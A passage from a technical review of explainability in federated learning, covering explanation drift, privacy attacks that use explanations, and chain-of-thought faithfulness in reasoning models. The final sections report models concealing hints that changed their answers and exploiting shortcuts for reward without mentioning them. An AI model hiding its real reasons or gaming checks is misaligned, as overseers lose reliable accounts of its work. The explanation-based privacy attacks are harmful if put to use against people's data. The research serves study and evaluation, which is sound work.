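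Leaf photographs gave much closer agreement. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained models to recognise crop diseases using five simulated clients. Federated training lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, from 99.4%. The federated models' Grad-CAM maps had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with the centralised model's, and agreement was slightly lower when the data were more unevenly divided.

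Several features of this study favoured agreement. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, and Grad-CAM produced maps of only 7 by 7 cells. Even unrelated models would produce somewhat correlated maps, because the maps partly reflect the image. When Saini and Manikandan replaced the centralised model's final layer with random weights, its Grad-CAM maps still had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. The federated models' Grad-CAM maps had much higher correlations with the centralised maps than that. With SmoothGrad, which produces finer maps, the correlations between federated and centralised maps were 0.61 to 0.67, lower than the 0.75 that remained after they randomised the final layer.

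Both studies also tried FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages clients from moving far from the shared weights during local training. It didn't consistently change the explanations in either study. In the brain study, the share of sites taking part in each round had more effect, and the federated models' explanations were more alike when that share was higher.

### Can federated training improve explanations?

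Neither correlation shows which model has the better explanations. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, tried to measure this for models that detect deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a face. They divided a standard dataset among five simulated clients, using a parameter α to control the split. A smaller α makes the clients' data differ more. They scored Grad-CAM maps by AOPC, the average drop in the model's output as the highlighted pixels are removed. They also measured how much the federated and centralised maps overlap. For this, they took the brightest fifth of each map and divided the area the two share by the total area they cover together.

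| Training | Accuracy | Mean AOPC | Standard deviation of AOPC | Overlap with centralised map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.3% | 0.069 | 0.308 | – |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.301 | 0.547 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.283 | 0.534 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.056 | 0.132 |

The two federated models with the most similar clients scored higher on faithfulness than the centralised model, although Shahid and Mehboob had expected federated training to make explanations less faithful. They suggest that averaging several clients' models may suppress accidental patterns that a single training run would pick up, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

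The improvement is small compared with the variation between images. The centralised model's standard deviation is more than four times its mean. The means are still precise because there are 12,037 test images, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the results cover only one trained model per setting, so variation between training runs might explain it.

AOPC is also a poor way to compare models, because a model whose output drops easily when any pixels are removed will score higher even if its heatmaps are no better. Saini and Manikandan warn about this problem, and their own results illustrate it. On Grad-CAM, their federated models scored better than the centralised model in the deletion test but slightly worse in the insertion test. Scoring random heatmaps for each model would help to show whether a high score reflects a good explanation or just a sensitive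 model. The deepfake result is therefore reasonable evidence that federated training need not ruin heatmaps, but weak evidence that it improves them.

At α = 0.1, the explanations barely agreed with the centralised map. Their overlap was 0.132, and two unrelated maps would overlap by about 0.11 by chance. Training for 30 rounds instead of ten made almost no difference. But the detector had failed too. It was about as accurate as one that labels every clip fake, because five out of six clips in the dataset are fake. The small standard deviation also shows that its output hardly changed, whichever pixels were masked.

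An accuracy check would catch that failure. The result at α = 0.3 is more worrying, because AOPC was below the centralised score while accuracy was still 94.4%. Shahid and Mehboob advise that explanations are safe at α = 0.3 and above, but the decline at 0.3, though very small, doesn't support that threshold. The study also used only one dataset, one type of network and five simulated clients, so it can't establish a safe level for other federations.

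Across these image studies, explanations changed most where federated training reduced accuracy the most. An engineer who can't pool the data to train a centralised model for comparison could at least treat a large loss of accuracy as a warning that the explanations may have changed too.

### How xFedAlign aligns explanations

Even when clients share a model, they may disagree about which features account for the same prediction, a problem known as explanation drift. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, try to reduce it during training. In each round, their method, xFedAlign, adds these steps to FedAvg:

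1. After ordinary local training, each client fits a small surrogate that imitates the model's predictions on the client's own data. To save time, clients do this only every second round.
2. The client applies a form of Integrated Gradients to the surrogate. It ignores the signs of the scores, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and averages the shares over its examples for each class.
3. It keeps only the largest shares, rounds them, adds random noise, and sends them to the server. For handwritten digits, it keeps 128 of 784 pixels.
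4. The server takes the median share for each feature and rescales the medians to add up to 1. It sends this consensus back to the clients.
5. Each client adjusts its surrogate so that its shares move closer to the consensus.

The client minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{sur}} + \beta \sum_c \mathrm{JSD}\big(E_i^{(c)} \,\|\, \Pi^{(c)}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model. The third measures how far client i's shares for class c, $E_i^{(c)}$, lie from the consensus $\Pi^{(c)}$. The weights α and β balance the terms (this α is unrelated to how evenly the data are divided). JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and at most about 0.69. Wasif and colleagues define drift as the average JSD over all clients and classes.

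Suppose three hospitals' average attributions for one class are the figures from the earlier example:

| Hospital | Age | Blood pressure | Share for age | Share for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| B | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Hospital C already matches the consensus (divergence 0), A is very close to it (0.003) and B is far from it (0.216), so the drift, which is the average of the three, is about 0.073. Hospitals A and C now appear to agree, although age raises the score at A and lowers it at C. A doctor would regard that as a serious disagreement, but xFedAlign does not detect it because it discards the signs.

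Wasif and colleagues designed the alignment step to change only the surrogates so that it would not reduce the model's accuracy. Because the explanations describe the surrogates rather than the model itself, the clients' explanations can converge while the shared model relies on the same features as before.

### How much drift does alignment remove?

Wasif and colleagues tested xFedAlign on six datasets with eight simulated clients. The table gives the results for unevenly divided data. "Local" means that each client explained the model with Integrated Gradients, without any coordination:

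| Dataset | FedAvg accuracy | xFedAlign accuracy | Local drift | xFedAlign drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.0% | 93.0% | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| News topics | 70.7% | 71.0% | 0.263 | 0.166 |
| Film reviews | 55.0% | 70.2% | 0.129 | 0.043 |
| Incomes | 79.7% | 79.9% | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Credit risk | 31.5% | 72.5% | 0.072 | 0.012 |

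xFedAlign had lower drift on every dataset, but on the photographs the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The large gains in accuracy on film reviews and credit risk are suspicious. The method is supposed to leave the training of the shared model unchanged, so it should not raise accuracy by 41 percentage points. Both tasks have two classes, and FedAvg's 31.5% on credit risk is worse than guessing. The baseline models were probably unstable, which makes the drift figures for those datasets hard to interpret too.

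The drift figures also use different reference points. Drift is the distance from the median-based consensus for xFedAlign, but from the clients' average for local explanations. This choice changes the result, since the same explanations from the three hospitals give shares with a drift of 0.073 from their median but only 0.059 from their average. A fairer test would measure every method against the same kind of reference.

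Wasif and colleagues come closer to this by varying one setting of xFedAlign at a time on the handwritten digits. Turning alignment off (β = 0) raised drift from 0.084 to 0.093. Other settings had larger effects, although they conclude that alignment is the main source of consistency. Removing the random noise raised drift to 0.133, an increase about five times as large. They suggest that noise smooths out the clients' peculiarities before the server takes the median.

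Noise may also explain this result. If the shares for a class add up to 1, the 128 retained pixels have an average share of less than 0.008, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would obscure shares that small. The researchers may have scaled the shares up before adding noise, but their published formula has no such step. Until someone checks the scale, it is unclear how much the consensus reflects what the clients sent.

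Disagreement also increased when each surrogate fit used four passes over the data instead of one, with drift rising to 0.116. Some of the agreement may therefore have arisen because the surrogates had not yet learned what was particular to their own client's model and data. The deletion and insertion scores hardly changed with the strength of alignment. Alignment may be harmless, or it may have changed the explanations too little for those tests to detect.

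The method adds little communication. For the digits, each client sends about 2.9 kilobytes of explanations per round, far less than the update for a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Training on an ordinary processor took about 1.7 times as long as with FedAvg.

### Poisoned explanations

A malicious client could send false attributions, perhaps to hide a model's dependence on a protected attribute. Wasif and colleagues simulated such clients on the handwritten digits and measured how many of the 128 most important pixels changed. When 20% of clients were malicious, about 2% of the pixels changed with xFedAlign, compared with 38% for the other methods. At 30%, the figures were 21% and 38%. At 40%, xFedAlign did no better than the others.

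The protection probably comes largely from the median. If seven clients give a pixel a share of about 0.01 and one gives it 0.9, the average is about 0.12 but the median is still about 0.01. However, the median conflicts with the secure aggregation that xFedAlign is supposed to use, because a server cannot compute a median from the sum of the clients' messages. It needs either the individual messages, which reveal more about each client, or a more elaborate cryptographic protocol.

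The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell which images the clients had trained on. With unevenly divided data, the attacker was right 57% of the time against FedAvg and 46% of the time against xFedAlign; random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Since the attack barely worked even against FedAvg, the difference is weak evidence of better privacy. It is unclear why xFedAlign would have helped, because the attack relied on the shared model's predictions and xFedAlign trains that model the same way as FedAvg.

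### Federated models that people can read

Clients wouldn't need surrogates if the shared model were interpretable by design, but few researchers have taken this approach. Tunduny and Shibwabo classified 18 of the 26 studies they reviewed as post hoc and only five as interpretable by design.

In 2022, Bárcena and colleagues used federated learning to train a system of fuzzy rules, which can apply to a case partially. For example, a patient aged 58 might count as "old" to a degree of 0.7. Each rule ends in a linear formula, as in "if the patient is old and blood pressure is high, the risk is 0.03 × age + 0.01 × pressure". The system uses only the rule that best matches the case, so a reader needs just one formula to follow a prediction.

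Each client learns its own rules and sends them once to the server, which merges them into a single list. Because the rules are readable, the server can detect and resolve some conflicts, such as when two hospitals send rules with the same conditions but different formulas. Suppose Hospital A multiplies age by 0.03 and Hospital C by 0.01. The server could average the two, weighted by the hospitals' 100 and 600 records, which gives about 0.013. The new rule is as easy to read as the old ones, but much closer to C's formula than to A's. FedAvg makes similar compromises when it averages deep networks, but nobody can see them in the resulting model.

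Merging also made the system longer. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues report that the federated system had more rules on average than a centralised one. A longer list of rules, like a larger decision tree, is harder to understand as a whole.

Nanda, Balija and Sahoo (2025), in *FedNAMs*, used neural additive models instead. These give every feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

$$\text{score} = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_K(x_K)$$

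Here β is a constant. Each function f depends on a single feature, so plotting it as a curve shows how the score changes with, say, age. The server averages the clients' curves for each feature. If one hospital's curve adds 0.6 to the score at age 60 and another's subtracts 0.4, their average adds 0.1. The averaged curve describes the shared model exactly, even though it fits neither hospital's patients. Because each function uses only one feature, the model can't represent interactions, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients.

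Nanda and colleagues divided a heart disease dataset among three clients. Maximum heart rate contributed most to the predictions at the first two clients, but the patient's sex contributed most at the third. The predicted risk rose with age at some clients and fell or fluctuated at others. Nanda and colleagues attribute this variation partly to differences in the clients' data and recommend adapting the models to each client. But the clients held parts of one dataset of 1,025 records, so chance differences between small samples could have produced much of the variation.

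They also report minimal loss of accuracy but give no figures. Wasif and colleagues give figures for a different readable design, a network whose last layer combines a few interpretable units. With evenly divided data, its accuracy on incomes was 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for FedAvg. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 98.6% for FedAvg, and with unevenly divided data the gap widened to 44.9% against 93.0%. Readable federated models therefore seem practical for some tabular data but not, so far, for images.

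### Should the clients agree?

Whether clients should agree on an explanation depends on why they disagree. If they disagree only because they use different background data or surrogate models, the disagreement doesn't help patients, and using the same method and comparison group would remove it.

Other disagreements reflect real differences between patients. Suppose eight clinics train a lung disease model together. At six of them, smoking has an average attribution share of 0.6 and dust exposure has 0.1. The other two are in mining towns, where dust has a share of 0.7. The median share for dust across the eight is 0.1, so the consensus gives little weight to the main hazard in the mining towns. xFedAlign would then push the mining clinics' surrogates towards that consensus. The median protects the consensus from a few malicious clients, but it also removes the influence of honest minorities,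 because the server can't distinguish the two using only their attributions.

Averaging can also hide patterns specific to individual clients. In one study that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed, clients trained models to detect cyberattacks from system logs, and the server combined their attention weights into a single map. The combined map was more general but harder to interpret, and it diluted these patterns.

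Fasano and colleagues recommend that clinics standardise how they collect data, to make the data more alike and the explanations more stable. Clinics can standardise their scanners and procedures, but their patient populations will still differ. For example, a children's hospital doesn't treat elderly patients. If clients adapt the shared model to their own populations, their models will differ too, and identical explanations would be unfaithful to at least some of those models.

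Low drift is therefore a poor goal in itself, though measuring drift can help find problems. A federation could have every client explain the same artificial or public test cases, using the same explanation method and background data. If the explanations still differ, the clients' models or surrogates must differ. If they match on these cases but differ on the clients' own patients, the patients are the likely cause, and the federation should publish each client's results alongside the average.

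## Do explanations leak the data that federated learning protects?

Clients that publish or exchange explanations also reveal information about their data. For example, in the three hospitals' linear risk score, an attribution is a feature's weight times its distance from the background mean. Every hospital has the model, so each knows that age has a weight of 0.02. If Hospital A explains the 60-year-old patient's risk with an attribution of +0.40 for age, the other hospitals can calculate that A's patients have a mean age of 60 − 0.40/0.02 = 40.

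Comparing two means can expose one person's data. Suppose Hospital A adds one patient to its 100 records and explains the same case again. The attribution falls to 0.392, which puts the new mean age at 40.4. The 101 ages therefore add up to about 4,080, compared with 4,000 before, so the new patient is about 80.

An attribution depends on the person's features and on how the model behaves on similar inputs. Models often behave differently near their training examples, so attackers can use attributions to find out who was in the training data. Attributions can also help them recover a person's features or copy the model.

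### Was this person in the training data?

Finding out whether a record was in the training data is called membership inference. If a model learned only from an HIV clinic's patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations give membership away. Half the records in their test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker sees each record's gradient explanation and measures how much the scores vary across features:

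$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2$$

The attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the variance of its explanation scores is below a threshold. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to them barely affect the output and their gradients are small. For example, scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 have a variance of 0.02, while scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which are more likely for a record near the boundary, have a variance of 1.5. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) refines the attack by comparing how likely a given variance is for members and for non-members.

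The attack did better than guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but not on census incomes or diabetic patients. Overfitting explains much of the difference. The hospital-stay model was right on 98% of its training records and 52% of new ones, while the income model scored 85% on both. The attack also failed on photographs, although those models had overfitted too. LIME and SmoothGrad explanations gave the attacker no advantage on any data. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because both methods run the model on unrealistic inputs. They see this as a possible flaw, since a faithful explanation should reflect that a model has memorised a record.

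The explanation did not improve the attack when the attacker also had the model's confidence scores or its loss on each record. Explanations therefore add the most privacy risk when a service otherwise releases only a label.

Later attacks succeeded on photographs. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes 25 attack studies, including one in which the attacker used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter. This attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. With 1,000 people in each group, that is 22 to 37 correct identifications and one false one. Average accuracy would not reveal this risk. A version without explanations also beat older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a stronger attack that uses only the explanation. Across 15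 explanation methods, it found up to 74.9% more leakage than previously reported.

Explanations that show training records reveal data directly, without any such inference. Shokri and colleagues trained models on 2,000 diabetic patients and, for each patient, listed the training records that most influenced the prediction. When they listed five records, 63% of patients appeared in their own explanation, including all the children under ten, who made up only about 0.2% of the data, or four patients. Influence functions could help an investigator trace a federated model's mistake, but they would expose people in the same way, and unusual patients would often be at the greatest risk.

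### Recovering a person's features

Feature inference threatens anyone whose prediction is explained, including people who were never in the training data. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, consider a loan applicant whose report lists Shapley values but omits the applicant's details. The applicant might post the report online, or the bank might send it to a contractor, without realising it is sensitive.

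The attacker submits similar records, such as those of a rival bank's customers, to the same service and collects their Shapley values. The attacker then trains a small network to predict the features from these values. On census data, with a neural network on Google Cloud and every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for random guesses drawn from similar records. For ages between 20 and 80, these errors would be about five and twelve years. The attack typically needed only 100 queries.

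An attacker with no data can send random inputs instead. To estimate an applicant's income, the attacker finds inputs whose Shapley values for income are close to the applicant's and averages their incomes. Luo and colleagues recovered at least 30% of features this way, with an average error of 0.14. Both attacks work best on the features that most influence the model's output, because changing those features changes their Shapley values the most.

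The first attack did little better than guessing on LIME explanations, with an error of 0.188. This does not show that LIME is safe, because the attack was designed for Shapley values. Removing a sensitive feature from the model does not fully protect it either. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations of models that had never received them, because other features correlate with these attributes.

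### Copying the model

An explanation can also help an outsider build a copy of the model. For a linear model, a single gradient explanation contains every weight. Milli and colleagues used gradient explanations to copy a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the copy reached 95% accuracy after ten explanations, while an attacker who saw only labels needed 1,000 queries. Counterfactuals help too, because each one lies close to the model's decision boundary. On census income data, a copy built from 1,000 queries with counterfactuals agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

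When an attacker copies a model, the owner loses a trade secret. Other people may also suffer, because the attacker can use the copy to prepare membership and feature attacks.

### What is different in a federation?

In horizontal federated learning, every client already has the model, so copying it is a concern only with outsiders. Clients can also compute gradient explanations themselves, so refusing to exchange explanations does not prevent membership tests. For example, if a patient has visited two hospitals, the second can run a membership test on its own copy of the record to find out whether the first used the patient's data for training.

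Exchanging explanations adds risks, because they may reach the server or competitors. The calculation that exposed Hospital A's mean age could also expose a bank's average customer income to its rivals. Methods in which every client explains a case also leave copies of the report in many places. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating such reports as sensitive data, with encryption, access limits and deletion dates.

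In vertical federated learning, the merged score that Wang proposed for the other party's features hides nothing if that party supplies only one feature. In a linear model, the merged score reveals no more than the predictions used to calculate it, but those predictions can also leak data. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) inferred another party's features without knowing how the target's data were distributed. They used the trained model and its predictions, so removing the explanations would not have stopped the attack.

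### Aggregates and short lists

One defence is to send only average explanations. Wasif and colleagues do this for each class in xFedAlign, though their privacy test was inconclusive. An average over thousands of records hides each record well, but if only one patient has a rare disease, the average for that class is that patient's explanation.

Averaging several clients' explanations of one case protects the clients but not the patient. In the hospitals' example, anyone who knows the pooled mean age can work out the patient's age from the pooled attribution. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because it would release the pooled attribution unchanged.

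Another defence is to release only the scores of the most important features. In their study of Shapley values, Luo and colleagues found that this limits how many features leak but not how accurately an attacker can recover them. On the census data, the average error was 0.082 when they released the scores of 20% of the features and 0.091 when they released all the scores. Rounding each score to one of five values also had little effect on the trained attack.

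*FedXDS*, by Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), uses short lists for a different purpose, to help training when clients' data differ. Each client shares only the pixels with the highest attributions in its images, after adding noise to them. The privacy guarantee weakens as two images become less alike. With their setting of ε = 20, the probability of any result can differ by a factor of up to 2.7 between images a distance of 0.05 apart, and by up to 485 million at a distance of 1. Their main proof also assumes that both images keep the same pixels. A slight change to an image could alter which pixels the client shares, so the noise may be too weak for the stated guarantee.

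### How much noise can an explanation take?

Noise makes attributions less revealing, but it can also change their order. Hospital A's attributions were +0.40 for age and +0.30 for blood pressure. If the noise happens to be −0.08 for age and +0.05 for pressure, the hospital releases 0.32 and 0.35, and pressure now appears to matter more. For two scores a distance d apart, with independent Laplace noise of average size b, the probability of a swap is

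$$P(\text{swap}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( 1 + \frac{d}{2b} \right) e^{-d/b}$$

With d = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the order changes 28% of the time.

Differential privacy for the patient's own features would need much more noise. Suppose the hospital limits each score to between −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing one patient's details with another's could then change each of the two scores by up to 1, for a total of 2, so the noise must have an average size of 2/ε. With ε = 1, the noise would reverse the scores' order 49% of the time, making the order almost random. Reducing the average noise to 0.1 would require ε = 20, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not suit explanations of single cases, because different people would have to receive nearly identical explanations.

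Protecting training records can take less noise, since one record usually has little effect on another person's explanation. Ben Hmida and colleagues capped extreme scores, hid some scores and added noise to the rest. This cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. That result concerns membership attacks. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points.

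An attacker can also request the same explanation repeatedly and average the answers to reduce the noise. With 100 independent answers, the typical error falls to a tenth. A service can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and returning it every time.

### Noise on explanations or on the model?

Gul and Homayounvala (2026) compared the two options in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*. They divided 8,000 card transactions, half of them fraudulent, evenly among three simulated clients and trained large sets of decision trees with little protection against overfitting. They added noise either to the SHAP values or to the numbers in the trees' leaves, using the same cap and a stated ε of 1.2 in both cases. The attacker learned from explanations of transactions whose membership in the training data was known, and was tested on 1,200 others.

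In the table, detection is the area under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing scores about 0.5 on these balanced data. The last two columns compare the explanations with the original ones:

| Set-up | Attack accuracy | Detection | Top-10 features kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised model | 61.67% | 0.901 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Federated, no noise | 51.58% | 0.899 | 100% | 0.980 |
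| Federated, noise on explanations | 49.75% | 0.899 | 80% | 0.793 |
| Federated, noise on model | 49.92% | 0.504 | 70% | 0.762 |

Only the attack on the centralised model clearly beat guessing. With 1,200 test cases, chance alone would often move the accuracy by one or two percentage points, so the federated model may have had no leak for the noise to remove. The researchers had also tuned the centralised model separately to overfit, so the drop in attack accuracy from 61.67% to 51.58% is not clear evidence that federated training reduced the leak.

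Adding noise to the explanations could not affect detection, because the model had already made its predictions. The same noise ruined detection when added to the trees' leaf values, probably because each prediction sums the values from hundreds of trees and accumulates their errors. Other private models might still work, since engineers could choose a different noise level or add the noise during training.

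The fidelity figure of 80% overlap probably describes a feature ranking averaged over many transactions, because the added noise would swamp most individual explanations. Gul and Homayounvala capped the length of each explanation (the square root of its summed squared scores) at 0.8, so the typical score across its 40 features could be at most about 0.13. Their formula implies noise with an average size of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 on each feature. An auditor could still learn which features matter overall, but a customer could not rely on the explanation of one blocked payment.

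The stated ε is also too low for that formula. Laplace noise must be scaled to the largest possible total change across all the scores, which is about 10 for two capped explanations of 40 features, so noise of average size 0.67 gives an ε of about 15. The low attack accuracy cannot make up for this weak guarantee, because the study used one random seed, clients with similar data and an attacker who did not adapt to the noise.

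### Which guarantee covers what?

Adding noise to explanations does not protect the model updates. In the fraud study, the clients still share their trees, and a tree 20 levels deep may have leaves that each describe a single transaction. Anyone who receives the trees can examine them without requesting an explanation.

Differentially private training protects the training records, and this protection extends to any explanation computed only from the finished model and the new case, such as a plain gradient. It does not cover SHAP values computed with a hospital's own records as background data, because that computation uses the records again.

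| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | One client's contribution | The total and the finished model |
| Differentially private training | Training records | New cases, separate background data and the model itself |
| Calibrated noise on explanations | The data for which engineers set the noise | Model updates, predictions and explanations that clients compute themselves |
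| Access limits on reports | Explained cases, from outsiders | Misuse by authorised people |

If a hospital uses the same records for training and as background data for explanations, the privacy budgets for the two uses add together. Neither budget covers the record of a new patient whose prediction is being explained, and Oksuz and colleagues list formal protection for that record as an open problem.

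## What changes when these ways of training are combined?

Most current language models combine deep learning with reinforcement learning. Developers train a network to predict text, then reward it for good answers. Reasoning models, which get a great deal of this reward training, write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought describing the model's real computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

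In reinforcement learning terms, however, each token of the text is an action. Developers commonly reward the final answer, and the basic training rule applies that reward to everything the model wrote:

$$\nabla J = E\Big[ R \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Here J is the expected reward, x is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position t, and R is the reward for the answer. R is the same for every token, so a right answer makes all the sentences before it more likely, whether or not the model used them to reach it. The reward does not depend on whether those sentences describe the model's computation accurately.

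Barez and colleagues describe a model that is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It wrongly writes that the third side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction and answers 30. The answer earns the full reward, although a reader who followed the written steps would get 33.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of written reasoning by planting a hint, a method that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 reasoning models with public weights:

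1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the text mentions the hint. Young reports that Anthropic's researchers found average rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

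Young's own average was much higher, at 69.7%, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies judged the texts differently. A second way of classifying Young's texts raised the average to 82.6%, so the judging method alone matters a good deal. Young also asked each question only once without a hint. If some answers would have changed to the hinted option anyway, the test counts those texts as unfaithful even though the hint had no influence.

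A faithfulness rate therefore applies to a model tested with a particular set of hints, and the type of hint made a large difference. Only 35.5% of the texts acknowledged a hint that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. Model size was a very weak predictor of the rate.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. A company that hides the reasoning and shows a short justification instead may be showing users the less faithful explanation.

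Agents often get information from emails or documents rather than from the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models with cues about a user's preferences, for example on a political question. They measured how often an answer follows the cue while the text records no decision to do so:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

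CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue, and VCR is the share of those whose text states the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision, the share of all answers that follow the cue without saying so (UAR) is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In every model, the text stated the decision less often when the same cue arrived through a tool instead of in the user's message. The text also stated it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as a browsing history. Many deployed agents work under these conditions, so tests that put the cue in the question may overstate how often the agents' text states the decision.

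*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions even without planted hints, for instance when a model argued for the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers.

### Left out, or untrue?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many units and layers, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. They replaced each text that had failed the hint test with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. In many settings it changed for more than 20% of the texts, and in one for 60%, so those texts had evidently contributed to the answer. A separate analysis found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly by changing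 the text the model writes before answering.

They also sampled many texts per question. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. This is weaker support than it looks. If each text had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would still be

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

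A user reads one text, not 16. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts hardly helped.

The objection is right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the text false, but an explanation that omits the deciding factor still fails a loan applicant, whatever we call that failure. Barez and colleagues therefore require a faithful text to disclose every critical cause, but not every internal step.

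### When the model needs the text

A stronger reply is that the purpose of the text may depend on how hard the question is. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything, so the text may play no part in finding the answer, but it may need the text to store intermediate results on a hard question, much as a person needs paper for long division.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by tampering with the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one written step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. If the answer stays right, the text did not determine it. For Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, the results were:

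| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors differed between the rows, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu used the same kind of error. Altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in hard arithmetic. The model is less reliable on hard questions, so it might have answered some of them wrong without any tampering, though its wrong answers did tend to repeat the planted content. A model with reasoning training followed planted errors much less often, but this doesn't necessarily mean it used the text less, because a model that corrects a false step is also using the text.

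METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran the hint test on tasks of this kind in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics questions they could not solve, along with clues that took some working out. One clue gave the answer as a sum that included the number of letters in a phrase. When the clues were too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

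This is a more lenient standard than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". If a model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream, and then works out 16 and 23, its reasoning passes because the steps are there, even though the dream is made up. The models were unreliable even on complex clues under the stricter standard, which requires a model to state that it used the clue. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all. Still, the result shows that written reasoning can be good evidence of whether a model used a clue, even when the model's own account is unreliable. A second model that read only the question, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

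### What reward does to the text

Rewarding right answers does not seem to make written reasoning less faithful in general. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In Anthropic's study, according to Young, more training of this kind improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. But when training taught models to exploit a hint to collect reward, under 2% of their texts mentioned it.

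Rewarding the appearance of the text is more dangerous. Suppose a coding model has a 30% chance of solving a task honestly, but can always pass the automatic check with a shortcut. Passing earns 1, and the developers subtract 0.8 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
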